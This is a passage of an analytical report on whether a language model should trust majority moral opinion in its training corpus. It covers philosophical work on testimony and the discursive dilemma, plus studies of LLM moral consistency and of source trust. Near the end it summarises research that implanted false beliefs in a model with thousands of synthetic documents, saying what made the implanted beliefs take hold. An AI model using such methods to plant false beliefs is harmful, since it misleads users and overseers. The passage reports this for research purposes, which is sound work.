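John Stuart Mill thought that other people's opinions should merely prompt a thinker to look for their reasons. Kelly replies that these opinions are evidence even if you already know all the reasons, because you may have assessed those reasons badly. If you read the arguments about eating meat and find one side convincing, then learn that most other people who read them independently were convinced by the other side, you have some reason to think you missed something.

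He also thinks that a crowd can outweigh someone who knows more than any of its members. On the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, contestants who asked the studio audience generally did better than those who phoned the friend they thought most likely to know. This is encouraging for a corpus, since few of its writers are moral philosophers, but the audience members answered without consulting each other.

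According to Goldman, a second opinion adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A guru's blind follower fails this test because he agrees with the guru either way. A follower who agrees 80% of the time also fails if he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong.

An example from Barnett's *Belief Dependence* shows why it matters whether people who agree reached their answers independently. Beth and Chad are taking a logic exam, and each, working alone, is right five times out of six. Suppose each question has two possible answers and you start with no idea which is correct. After you see Beth's answer, your odds that it is correct are 5 to 1, or about 83%. If Chad copies her blindly, his agreement changes nothing. If he worked independently, he was five times as likely to give that answer if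 it is correct as if it is not, so your odds rise to 25 to 1, or about 96%.

Now suppose that Chad copies Beth's answer but then checks it, correcting half of her mistakes and never changing a correct answer. He is certain to agree with her if she is right and has a 50% chance of agreeing if she is wrong, so his agreement doubles your odds to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. Someone who took her view of care homes from a newspaper, then thought about it carefully when her mother became ill, may be like this Chad.

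Jennifer Lackey argues that this kind of critical reliance is often what people have in mind when they call someone's belief dependent. In Barnett's account of her view, a person who relies autonomously on a source considers how reliable it is, watches for reasons to doubt it, and compares its claims with her own beliefs. Her agreement then adds some support. The agreement of someone who merely parrots a source adds none, but Lackey thinks this is because parroting is irrational, so we need no separate principle that dependent opinions do not count.

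Barnett thinks that how much a majority proves depends on whether its members' beliefs are independent of one another. In one example, millions of people tell the sex of a chick by watching how it walks, using a rule that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. One other person uses an equally good rule about head movements. The millions say that a chick is male, and she says that it is female. We should be no more confident in one answer than in the other, because once we know what one of the millions thinks, we know what the rest of them think. This is true even though everyone involved is equally rational and the millions may each have discovered their rule separately.

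He therefore calls one person's belief completely dependent on another's if, before learning what either concluded, you could be certain of the first belief given the second. Two beliefs are completely independent if, whether you suppose that the claim is true or that it is false, learning one belief does not change the probability of the other. The supposition is necessary because two reliable people will usually agree simply by both being right.

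The account helps with people who have never met but judge by the same rule. Suppose a million people oppose care homes because of the commandment to honour their father and mother. If the commandment plainly settled the matter, you could predict all their views from any one of them, and the million would count as one voice. But other people who accept the commandment think a good home honours a frail parent better than exhausted children can, so the million count as more than one voice, though far fewer than a million.

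An opinion isn't valuable just because it is hard to predict. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, when he gives the opposite answer. You can't be sure what he will write, but once you know Beth's answer, you learn only about the die from his. People who disagree online because they enjoy arguing are often like Chad. By contrast, Angelina Grimké grew up in a slaveholding family in South Carolina, so you would have expected her to support slavery, but she became an abolitionist, partly because she had seen how slaveholders treated people.

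David Coady (not C. A. J. Coady, discussed earlier) rejects the principle that non-independent opinions add nothing. In *When experts disagree* (2007), he argues that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, and he offers a qualified defence of going by the numbers. But he thinks there is some truth in the principle, which he explains with economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people decide in turn and can see what earlier people chose. If the first two customers choose one of two restaurants, the third may sensibly join them even though a friend recommended the other, and so may everyone after her. The long queue then reflects little more than what the first two knew. Something similar probably happens in forum threads when the first few replies agree.

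Kelly offers defenders of common consent a reply that applies to moral beliefs too. Even if many people got a belief from the same source, each could have abandoned it after further experience, so its persistence needs explaining. The reply is weaker when people never think about the belief, because its persistence is then unsurprising. Moral beliefs surely vary in how much people think about them. Parents who grew up thinking it right to hit children have to reconsider when they have children of their own, but hardly anyone has to reconsider a view about a distant war.

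A reader of a corpus rarely knows which writers copied, which checked and which thought for themselves, so she should allow for all the possibilities. If you thought it equally likely that Chad had copied Beth blindly and that he had worked independently, their agreement would raise your confidence from 83% to about 89%, which is higher than if you knew he had copied and lower than if you knew he had worked independently. The agreement would also make it more likely that he had copied, because blind copiers always agree.

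Agreement between opinions also does not show how much evidence lies behind them. In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) imagine that Ahmed has seen 100 tosses of a coin, 30 of them heads, and Beatrice has seen ten, three of them heads. Both think that the next toss has a 30% chance of landing heads. If they saw different tosses, they have 110 between them, but if Ahmed's 100 included Beatrice's ten, they have only 100. Babic and colleagues recommend combining people's evidence, with overlap removed, instead of combining their conclusions. Someone who reads a thousand verdicts on factory farming can rarely do this, because she cannot tell how many of the writers saw the same film about it.

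### Whether people are right about morality more often than not

So far we have assumed that writers do better than chance. If they do worse on some moral question, following the majority makes a reader more likely to be wrong. We can't tell from the corpus alone which is true. Suppose 60% of independent writers say that eating meat is wrong. We would expect this equally if eating meat is wrong and people are right 60% of the time, or if it is not wrong and people are right 40% of the time. A reader needs some other reason to think that people are good judges of the question, and as we saw earlier, there is no independent way to check moral judgement.

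Slavery is an obvious reason to doubt that the majority is right. For most of recorded history, few of the people whose writing survives condemned it as an institution. Aristotle defended it in the *Politics*, though he mentions people who thought it contrary to nature. If a model trained in 1700 on everything then in print had followed the majority, it would probably have concluded that slavery was permissible, and more old books would only have increased its confidence.

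One reply is that people can be bad judges of slavery and still be good judges of most moral questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person's competence depends on the class of questions considered. Suppose that 90% of moral questions are easy and people get them right 80% of the time, while the other 10% are misleading and people get them right only 30% of the time. The average person is then right 75% of the time. The majority of a very large group judging independently is right about every easy question and wrong about every misleading one, so it is right 90% of the time. A reader would therefore do better by always following the majority than by following a random individual, even though the majority would sometimes be terribly wrong.

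This seems right, but it helps a model least on contested questions, where it most needs help. The easy questions are presumably ones on which writers hardly disagree, such as whether it is wrong to break a promise for no reason. Nobody has shown that contested questions are easy, and continued disagreement about them suggests that many are not. In the example above, a reader could tell a misleading question from an easy one because the majority was 70% instead of 80%, but for real questions we don't know these figures in advance.

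A second reply is that we might expect a majority to be right only if its members are informed and impartial and have heard from everyone the practice affects. Slaveholders had a strong interest in thinking slavery permissible, and many other people had never heard an enslaved person describe it. The majority that accepted slavery was also often a majority only of the people who could vote or publish. According to the 1860 census, 57% of the people in South Carolina were enslaved, so a vote that included them would almost certainly have rejected slavery.

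I would not put too much weight on that last point, since people can object to their own enslavement without objecting to slavery. Some freed slaves in ancient Rome later owned slaves. The appeal to good conditions also means that the model should count what people would have written in better conditions, which nobody knows. A corpus records only what they wrote in their actual conditions. A reader could try to give more weight to writers who seem informed and disinterested, but she would again have to assess people she cannot identify.

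The third reply is that the direction in which opinion changes may be better evidence than the majority view at any one time. Opposition to slavery grew until nearly everyone shared it, and it has not since declined. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who approved of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. A reader in 1958 who had noticed that approval was growing might have judged the question better than one who followed the majority.

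But trends can go the wrong way. In the early twentieth century eugenics became popular among educated people in many countries, and about thirty American states passed laws allowing doctors to sterilise people without their consent. Someone who followed the trend in 1925 would have been wrong. We are confident that opinion about slavery improved and that opinion about sterilisation got worse for a time, but this confidence comes from our present moral views, not from the trends. Following a trend also requires knowing when people wrote, and a corpus often lacks dates.

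A modern corpus does have one advantage over the library of 1700. Most of its text is recent, so its majority condemns slavery, and a model that follows the majority will get slavery right. If most people today are wrong about something else, perhaps how we treat animals or prisoners, the model will be wrong about that too. The large number of writers who agree gives little protection against such errors, since they grew up with many of the same influences.

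### Weighing unknown voices against a view of one's own

So far the reader has had no opinion of her own. Philosophers have written more about what to do when you have an opinion and others disagree. Barnett distinguishes two main positions. On conciliatory views, you should revise your opinion when a reliable person with the same evidence disagrees with you, even if you assessed that evidence perfectly. On steadfast views, you need not revise if you assessed the shared evidence correctly.

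This dispute matters less to a model than one might expect. Almost everyone, conciliatory or steadfast, agrees that other people's opinions count as evidence when you have nothing else to go on, and a model has nothing else at the start of pretraining. Both sides have also thought that the number of people who share an opinion means little unless they reached it independently. Adam Elga, who takes the conciliatory side, calls it completely uncontroversial that an additional opinion should move you only as far as you count it as independent of those you have already considered.

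The dispute begins to matter if a model can weigh reasons for itself by the end of training. Suppose a reader has worked through the arguments about eating meat and is 80% confident that it is wrong. She then learns that most of a million writers think it is not wrong. If the writers were independent and each right 55% of the time, she should give up her view almost entirely. If they share errors as in the beta-binomial model above, their majority is right about 84% of the time, which favours their answer by odds of about 5.25 to 1. Her own odds were 4 to 1 the other way. On a conciliatory view she should now be about 43% confident that eating meat is wrong, and another million writers of the same kind should not lower this further. But she would need to be fairly sure of the 84% figure to reason this way, and she cannot be on a contested moral question.

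Lackey (2010) argues in *What should we do when we disagree?* that steadfast views have difficulty explaining why you should eventually give in when enough independent people disagree with you, and that conciliatory views can give too much weight to a single dissenter when many people agree with you. She proposes that how far you should revise your belief depends on how much justified confidence you had in it to start with. This fits the earlier examples of the stranger who denied well-known and doubtful claims about Lisbon and the bridge.

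These views mostly concern peers, people who are as likely as you are to be right. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* uses this idea to explain why taking someone's word on a moral question seems strange. John believes eating meat is permissible because Stephanie told him so. The paper argues that if she knows no more than he does about animals and is no less biased or tired, she is only his peer, and it is odd to replace your own judgement with a peer's.

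That explanation is a weaker objection to relying on a crowd. Kelly points out that if nine people independently agree on an answer to a sum that differs from yours, you should usually accept theirs, even if you know you are the best of the ten at arithmetic, because you are more likely to have made a mistake than they are to have all made the same one. On a moral question, a shared mistake is often the more likely explanation, because the nine may have had the same upbringing or read the same newspaper. A reader who accepted the majority's verdict on each moral claim separately could also end up with contradictory verdicts, even if every writer was consistent.

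## Why following the majority on each claim can produce contradictions

Suppose three people write about eating meat. Ann thinks that killing animals for food causes needless serious harm and that causing such harm is wrong, so she concludes that killing animals for food is wrong. Ben agrees with her about the harm but thinks that causing it is wrong only if the victim is a person. Cara agrees with Ann that causing needless serious harm is wrong, but she doesn't think that a quick death on a good farm is a serious harm. Ben and Cara therefore both deny that killing animals for food is wrong.

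| | Killing animals for food causes needless serious harm | Causing needless serious harm is wrong | Killing animals for food is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three writers is consistent, but a reader who believed the majority about each claim would accept the first two and reject the third, which follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described a version of it in courts. Most judges may find that a contract was valid, and most may find that the defendant did what it forbade, yet most may also find him not liable.

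Other ways of combining opinions have the same problem. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. Each expert's GDP estimate is the product of the other two. The median estimates are 106,000 euros per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of 2,900 billion euros, but the first two imply a GDP of 2,756 billion. Averages conflict too, because the average estimates of the first two imply a GDP of 3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion.

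Dietrich and List also describe rules that choose, from the consistent sets of views, the one that differs least in total from the individuals' views. Such a rule can't produce a contradiction, but it may produce a tie. If we count differences claim by claim, Ann's, Ben's and Cara's views tie, since each differs from the other two on four points in total. Applying the rule also requires each person's views on every claim, which a corpus rarely contains.

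### Pettit's three strategies

In *When to Defer to Majority Testimony — and When Not*, Pettit (2006) uses the dilemma to explain why deferring to a majority seems sensible in some cases and not in others. He assumes that the other people are as intelligent, informed and impartial as you are, and that everyone formed their view without deferring to anyone else. Suppose you remember a car going through a red light, but most of the other bystanders say the light was green. Pettit thinks you should accept their word, and the jury theorem supports him. But suppose you believe abortion is wrong and discover that most of these people disagree. He says most of us would think it self-abasing to change your mind for that reason alone, even though the theorem may apply here too.

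Pettit's explanation is that the belief about the traffic light has few connections with your other beliefs, so you can give it up without changing any of them, except perhaps your opinion of your eyesight that day. The belief about abortion belongs to a web of beliefs about, for example, what a foetus is and when killing is justified. If you give it up because the majority disagrees, you have three ways of dealing with the rest of the web, and Pettit finds a fault in each.

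The local strategy is to change only the belief that the majority has challenged. If Ann comes to believe that killing animals for food is not wrong, but still believes that it causes needless serious harm and that causing such harm is wrong, her new belief contradicts the ones she kept. Pettit compares this to double vision.

The global strategy is to change every belief that a majority rejects, but Pettit writes that majorities "may make for rotten advisors". Suppose a reader called Dan starts out rejecting all three claims about meat. He finds that most writers accept the first two and reject the third, so he changes his mind about only the first two. He now has the contradictory views in the bottom row of the table.

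The local-to-global strategy is to change one belief and then make any other changes needed to restore consistency. If Dan starts with the first claim, he accepts that killing animals for food causes needless serious harm. He needs no other changes and ends up with Ben's views. If he starts with the second claim, he ends up with Cara's. His belief about harm therefore depends on which majority he happened to hear about first.

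Dan could avoid an arbitrary order by considering claims from the largest majority to the smallest and rejecting any that contradicts those he has already accepted. Suppose 70% of writers think that causing needless serious harm is wrong, 65% think that killing animals for food causes such harm, and 55% think that killing animals for food is not wrong. Dan would accept the first two claims and conclude, against the 55%, that killing animals for food is wrong. This policy seems reasonable if he can trust the percentages. In a corpus, however, a few prolific posters could skew them enough to reverse the order.

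A model at the start of pretraining has no existing beliefs to protect, so it can't make Ann's mistake. But if it formed each belief by following the majority, it would have the same problem Dan had with the global strategy.

Together, the three majorities in the table produce a contradiction, so at least one of them must be wrong. A reader can know this without making any moral judgement of her own, whereas most checks on moral opinion require one, but she doesn't learn which majority is wrong.

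### How large a majority has to be

Pettit suggests deferring only to a supermajority, such as 70%. Suppose 70% of people accept that killing animals for food causes needless serious harm, and 70% accept that causing such harm is wrong. At least 40% must then accept both claims. If those people are consistent, they also accept that killing animals for food is wrong, so at most 60% can reject that third claim. Dan would accept the first two claims, and no 70% majority could require him to reject the third.

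The size of the supermajority matters. Pettit points out in a paragraph added to a 2007 reprint that a 60% rule can still fail. If 60% of people accept each of the first two claims, as few as 20% may accept both, so the other 80% can reject the third.

List (2006), in *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, shows that a 70% rule can also produce contradictions when there are more claims. In his example, four people each reject a different one of four claims. His claims are just letters, but claims about meat fit the same pattern.

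| | Killing animals for food does them serious harm | Any harm it does them is needless | Causing needless serious harm is wrong | Killing animals for food is not wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writer 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writer 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Writer 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share accepting | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Each writer is consistent, and each claim has the support of three writers in four, but the four claims can't all be true.

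List gives a general rule for how large the majority must be. A set of claims is minimally inconsistent if the claims can't all be true, but removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. The four claims in the table are an example. The claims "lying is wrong", "lying is not wrong" and "lying and stealing are both wrong" are inconsistent but not minimally so, because the first two contradict each other without the third. Let k be the number of claims in the largest minimally inconsistent set among the claims under consideration and their negations. If you accept only claims that more than (k − 1)/k of a group of consistent people accept, your beliefs will be consistent.

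The case where k is 10 shows why. Suppose more than 90% of a group accept each of ten claims. Then, for each claim, fewer than 10% don't accept it. Even if these are different people for each claim, they make up less than the whole group, so at least one person accepts all ten. If the claims were inconsistent, that person would be inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption that each member of the group is consistent.

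Support must therefore exceed two thirds when k is 3, 90% when k is 10, and 99% when k is 100. As List notes, k usually grows as the claims become more numerous and complicated, so the threshold approaches unanimity. People's moral views involve many connected claims about harm, promises, desert, families and so on. With a threshold high enough to guarantee consistency across all of them, a model could believe that torturing someone for fun is wrong, but it would have to suspend judgement on almost everything people argue about.

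List doubts that human beings can be fully consistent and proposes a weaker standard. A person is k-consistent if her beliefs include no minimally inconsistent set of k or fewer claims. Someone who believes both that lying is always wrong and that it is not is blatantly inconsistent. Someone whose smallest contradiction involves 1,589 claims is 1,588-consistent, and we would hardly blame her for not noticing it. If a reader accepts only claims with more than 90% support, her beliefs will be 10-consistent as long as the people she follows are 10-consistent. This is a much more realistic standard for writers on the web than full consistency. A large contradiction can still do harm if someone who needs an excuse uses different parts of it at different times.

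Supermajority rules can also leave gaps in a reader's beliefs. Under a 70% rule, a reader may accept both that killing animals for food causes needless serious harm and that causing such harm is wrong, while only 40% of people accept that killing animals for food is wrong. Neither that verdict nor its denial reaches 70%, so the rule gives her no belief about it, even though the verdict follows from two things she believes. List compares this to the lottery paradox, in which you believe of each of a million tickets that it will lose, and also that one of them will win. Only a unanimity rule avoids such gaps in general. The reader could fill the gap by drawing the conclusion herself, but she would then be relying on her own reasoning rather than what people say about killing animals for food.

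List points out that someone who is right about each of two claims 70% of the time, independently, is right about both only 49% of the time. Suppose that two claims about harm are true and together imply that killing animals for food is wrong, and that a very large number of independent writers are each right about either claim 70% of the time. About 70% will accept each claim, but only about 49% will accept both. If the other 51% therefore see nothing wrong in killing animals for food, the majority will be right about both premises and wrong about the conclusion. So contradictory majorities can arise even among fairly good judges, and in this case the reader should trust the majorities on the premises. But many people are surer that there is nothing wrong with eating a roast chicken than they are of any principle about harm, and they would reject one of the premises instead.

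A reader can also avoid the contradiction by having degrees of confidence instead of yes-or-no beliefs. If she gives Ann, Ben and Cara each a one-in-three chance of being right about everything, she will be two-thirds confident of each of the first two claims and one-third confident that killing animals for food is wrong. These figures are consistent, and the contradiction appears only if she rounds them to yes or no. List replies that his subject is yes-or-no belief, and that nobody can work out the right degrees of confidence without fairly precise assumptions about how reliable the speakers are and how far they depend on each other. As we have seen, such assumptions are hard to defend for moral claims in a corpus.

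### Writers who speak to different claims

List's guarantee assumes that the reader counts support for every claim across the same group of people. A corpus doesn't meet this assumption because each writer discusses only a few claims, and many discuss only one.

Suppose ten people on an animal-welfare site write that killing animals for food causes needless serious harm. Ten people on a philosophy forum write that causing needless serious harm is wrong, without mentioning animals. Ten people on a cookery site write that there is nothing wrong with killing animals for food. A reader who counts only the people who discuss each claim will find unanimous support for all three, though they can't all be true. None of these people has contradicted themselves, because each made only one claim.

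This is an inference from List's proof, not a conclusion he draws. The proof depends on at least one person belonging to every supermajority, but here the three groups have no members in common. No threshold can prevent contradictions in this case, because they can arise even when everyone who discusses a given claim agrees about it.

If all thirty people had given consistent answers about all three claims, at least one claim would have had at most twenty supporters. So these writers have some hidden disagreement. Perhaps the cooks think a quick death isn't a serious harm, or perhaps some of the philosophers eat meat and think needless harm to a chicken doesn't matter much. A reader can't tell which from what they wrote.

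She could count silence as a lack of support. *Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy* (2017), a paper on voting, counts support only among those who don't abstain, but notes that one could instead require a fixed number of supporters however many people abstain. If the reader requires support from more than two thirds of all thirty writers, she accepts none of the three claims, since each has only ten supporters. This restores the guarantee, but in a real corpus it would leave her with almost no beliefs, because nearly every claim is discussed by only a tiny fraction of the writers. She could not even accept that torture for fun is wrong, since, as we saw, few writers say so outright.

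The problem is probably worst where people discuss different topics in separate groups. On a general forum, the people who argue about meat also argue about harm, and their replies to each other expose the conflict. When the groups never meet, a reader has to notice for herself that the cooks' claims conflict with those of the other two groups taken together.

### How consistent language models' moral judgements are

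This does not show that models contradict themselves, since a model need not follow the majority on each claim. Several studies from 2026 have tested models' consistency, mostly by asking them about the same case in different ways.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had another model rewrite each post in several ways and asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was to blame. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. This means little, because the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4–13% of the posts when nothing had changed. Retelling the same events from another point of view altered 24.3%.

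How the question was asked mattered even more. Two structured versions of the instructions produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. With a third version that had no instructions, all three matched in only 35.7% of cases. Some of that drop may come from how the free-form answers were sorted into categories. Another model did the sorting, and two people who tried the same task agreed on only about 66% of a difficult sample.

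Newer models did better on a much smaller test. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten pairs of differently worded descriptions of the same dilemma. Each model gave matching verdicts on at least nine pairs. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and Madur counted only yes-or-no verdicts, which are easier to keep consistent than the Reddit study's five categories of blame.

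A model can also be consistent without judging well. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) separately tests whether a model's verdict stays the same when the options are reordered and whether it holds up when the user gives a slanted account of events. Training models on moral arguments they had scored themselves made them "decisive but pliable", in the words of the paper's subtitle.

The clearest test of contradiction asks a model about a claim and its opposite. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford an operation that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree that he should rob it, or that he should not. Across the 14 dilemmas, four small open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) approved of the action 24%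 of the time when the statement said "should". They disagreed with the "should not" statement 77% of the time, which Elkins and Chun counted as approval of the action. Among American commercial models, approval rose from 25% with "should" to 34% with "should not" across all the dilemmas, and from 40% to 98% on the robbery.

Someone who disagrees that the repairman should not rob the store doesn't necessarily approve of the robbery, since they might think that he may do either. But human coders who read 198 of the answers found only one that took this view. They did find that the agree-or-disagree count exaggerated approval, since 39 of the 102 answers it treated as approving were not. In 13% of the 198, the model's explanation contradicted its own decision. The instability is therefore real but smaller than the raw percentages suggest. It also varies by model. Elkins and Chun measured it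 with an index from 0 to 1, and letting Grok 4.1 reason first cut its index from 0.47 to 0.20.

A model whose verdict on the robbery depends on the word "not" has no moral belief about the case in this report's sense, so there is no belief to justify.

Contradictions between different statements are harder to detect. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, told three open-weight models to reason as a deontologist, a utilitarian or a virtue ethicist, and asked each model three variants of a question about the same scenario. They used Gemini and human annotators to translate the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what must be so and what may be so, and checked each pair of answers for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the scenario and the ethical theory. The translation may have created some of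 these contradictions, and two of the models were small, with seven and eight billion parameters. The questions also differed slightly in the moral tension they raised, so some differences between answers may have been reasonable.

Rankings provide a test closer to Pettit's problem. Suppose one writer ranks three acts, from worst to least bad, as wounding a bystander, destroying a temple and betraying a friend. A second ranks them temple, betrayal, wounding, and a third ranks them betrayal, wounding, temple. Two of the three think wounding is worse than destroying the temple, two think destroying the temple is worse than betrayal, and two think betrayal is worse than wounding. Condorcet noticed that majority preferences can form a cycle like this even when each voter's ranking is consistent.

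Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for such circles in five models. They gave each model short descriptions of two wrongs and asked which was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical well-being, and the questions covered all 21 pairs of principles. They repeated this at six levels of severity and with the options in both orders, which gave 60 sets of answers across the five models. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each option instead of collecting written replies.

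The model's preferences fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. Only eight sets fitted a ranking that the model followed with at least 90% probability on every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Swapping the order of the options changed the ranking, or which preferences failed to fit one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, the swap moved physical harm from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad.

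Wasson and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities could have come from a mixture of rankings. A model would pass this test if it answered each question as a randomly chosen writer would and every writer had a consistent ranking of all seven wrongs, even if its most likely answers went in a circle. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed, so a crowd of consistent people can't by itself explain most of the results. Writers who each compared only one pair of wrongs could produce sets that fail, for the same reason as the cooks and philosophers above. But the effect of swapping the options suggests that much of the inconsistency has nothing to do with anyone's moral views. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would help.

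Averaging hid most of this inconsistency. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets of answers, four of the five models had a single consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, much as most people rank them. For three of those four models, the average ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets. This is the reverse of the majority case, where a group can contradict itself although each member is consistent.

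## What training does with anonymous and conflicting sources

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what each writer wrote, and it does not apply any of these rules for combining opinions. A model can do this very well for writers who disagree without taking a side.

### Predicting a disagreement

Suppose that a corpus contains many passages beginning "Eating meat is morally", and that the next word is "wrong" in 70% of them and "acceptable" in the other 30%. Let p be the probability that the model gives to "wrong", and suppose it gives the rest to "acceptable". Each time, the training procedure penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Its average penalty is therefore

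−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

The average penalty is lowest when p is 0.7, where it is about 0.61. A model that gave the majority answer, "wrong", a probability of 99% would have an average penalty of about 1.39, because it would incur large penalties on the other 30% of passages. The formula does not depend on whether eating meat is in fact wrong.

The best prediction shifts when the context gives evidence about the writer. Suppose two thirds of the passages come from an animal-welfare site, where 95% of writers say "wrong", and one third from a cookery site, where 20% do. Together they produce the 70%. The model isn't given the web addresses, but one passage mentions a recipe. Recipes appear in 10% of the welfare posts and 80% of the cookery posts, so the probability that this passage comes from the welfare site falls from 67% to 20%, and the best probability for "wrong" falls from 70% to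 35%. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for inferring what kind of person is writing, even when the writer is anonymous.

A hearer could do the same arithmetic, but her 70% would be her confidence that a claim is true. If the claim is that eating meat is wrong, she may give up meat as a result. The model's 70% is a forecast of what people write. In 1700, a forecast that the next author to mention slavery would accept it would usually have been correct, even though slavery was wrong. Pretraining also never requires a model to reach a view, or to act as if it had one, as someone must when deciding whether to move her father into a care home.

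A model fresh from pretraining may have no moral belief, in this report's sense, about eating meat, because it will continue an animal-rights leaflet one way and a butcher's newsletter another. It comes closer to having a belief about torture for fun, since few contexts make it likely to express approval. Developers later train the model on people's ratings of its answers, which favours the voices that fit the raters' preferences and instructions.

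### When the wrong answers agree with each other

Training might favour the truth where the text is evenly divided, because true answers fit together and mistakes are often scattered. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely reproduced these frequencies would give the correct answer half of the total probability it gave to answers the problem generator could produce.

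When the wrong answers were random slips, a model with 86 million parameters modestly favored the correct answer, giving it 59% of the time, and smaller models showed no preference for it. When one false rule produced all the wrong answers to a type of problem, the same model showed no preference for the correct answer, giving it 48.8% of the time. The figure was slightly below half because the false answers were shorter, and shorter strings get more probability.

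The usual test makes the advantage look much bigger because it compares the correct answer with a single wrong one. On that test, the same model gave the correct answer a higher probability in 87% of pairs. But random errors can take a dozen forms. If a model puts half of its probability on the correct answer and divides the other half among those errors, the correct answer will be more probable than any one of them, even though the model is as likely to be wrong as right.

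One other consistent false rule was an exception to this pattern. It did lose ground to the correct answers, and Krestnikov could not say why. This is also one preprint about small models and simple problems, so it is limited evidence. But moral errors seem more like a consistent rule than random slips. Defenders of slavery in the American South repeated a few shared arguments, for instance that the Bible permits it and that slaves lived better than factory workers. If the result carries over from mathematics to morality, which nobody has shown, training would not filter out a mistake that many writers make for the same reasons.

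### Learning which sources to rely on

Besides frequency, it may matter how useful a source is for predicting the rest of the corpus. A Wikipedia article on Cleopatra, unlike an anonymous joke about her, helps predict what thousands of other pages say about her. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first posted in 2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked whether a model could learn such a difference and then learn more from new text that looked reliable.

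The experiment used a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters and a dataset of 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each. Each person had a random string as an alias, so Cleopatra might become "xyz". Some training documents were definitions that linked an alias to a name. Others were questions and answers that used only the alias, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". Every definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers in the other documents, while those with the unreliable tag never did, so the model might read that "abc" was Socrates and elsewhere that abc lived in the United Kingdom.

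In the first round of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), the model saw definitions and questions for about 1,000 people under each tag. In the second round it saw only definitions, for new people with new aliases. These were all correct, so nothing in the second round rewarded the model for treating the two tags differently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked it about the new people. Over 20 runs, it answered more questions correctly when the definition had carried the reliable tag. They describe the differences as small but significant.

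Several details bear on whether this is a kind of trust. The model learned to predict both sorts of definition equally well, so it had not ignored the unreliable ones, but it drew on them less when answering questions. The tag had no effect when it was right only half the time. At 95%, the model relied on it too heavily and absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, much as people believe a reputable newspaper even when it is wrong.

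The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with size, but it vanished when the name came before the alias in the definition. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, which they could not explain. With the standard word order, they also could not tell from the model's internal activity which tag an alias's definition had carried. The model therefore probably does not look up the source when it answers. The tag seems to affect how the model stores a statement, or how readily it uses it later.

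*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), a later paper, describes the effect more flatteringly, as inference to the best explanation, in which the model learns that a source is reliable because its reliability would explain why the consequences of its statements keep turning up elsewhere. This is close to how a reductionist thinks a hearer should reason about a stranger. The experiments are compatible with this description, but they don't show that the model reasons in anything like this way.

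Krasheninnikov and colleagues used artificial data and left testing on real models' training data to future work. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) came somewhat closer to those conditions in *Believe It or Not* and found that the source mattered much less. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 machine-written documents supporting a false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then rewrote the documents so that the claims came from well-known people and institutions, from invented ones, or from nobody recognisable. The model came to believe the claim to about the same extent each time.

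Other changes mattered more. Documents worked better when they were consistent with each other and directly supported the claim, and it typically took 2,000 to 10,000 of them before the model treated the claim as true. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, although this also made the documents more generic. It also mattered how well the claim fitted what the model already knew. A model trained to think that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

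These results don't contradict the tag experiment, since the random tags predicted accuracy perfectly in the first round and no institution is perfectly reliable. But famous institutions do have track records in the pretraining data, so one might have expected their names to make some difference. The worry is that a few thousand consistent pages of moral claims may influence a model more than any information about who wrote them.

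### Labelling the sources

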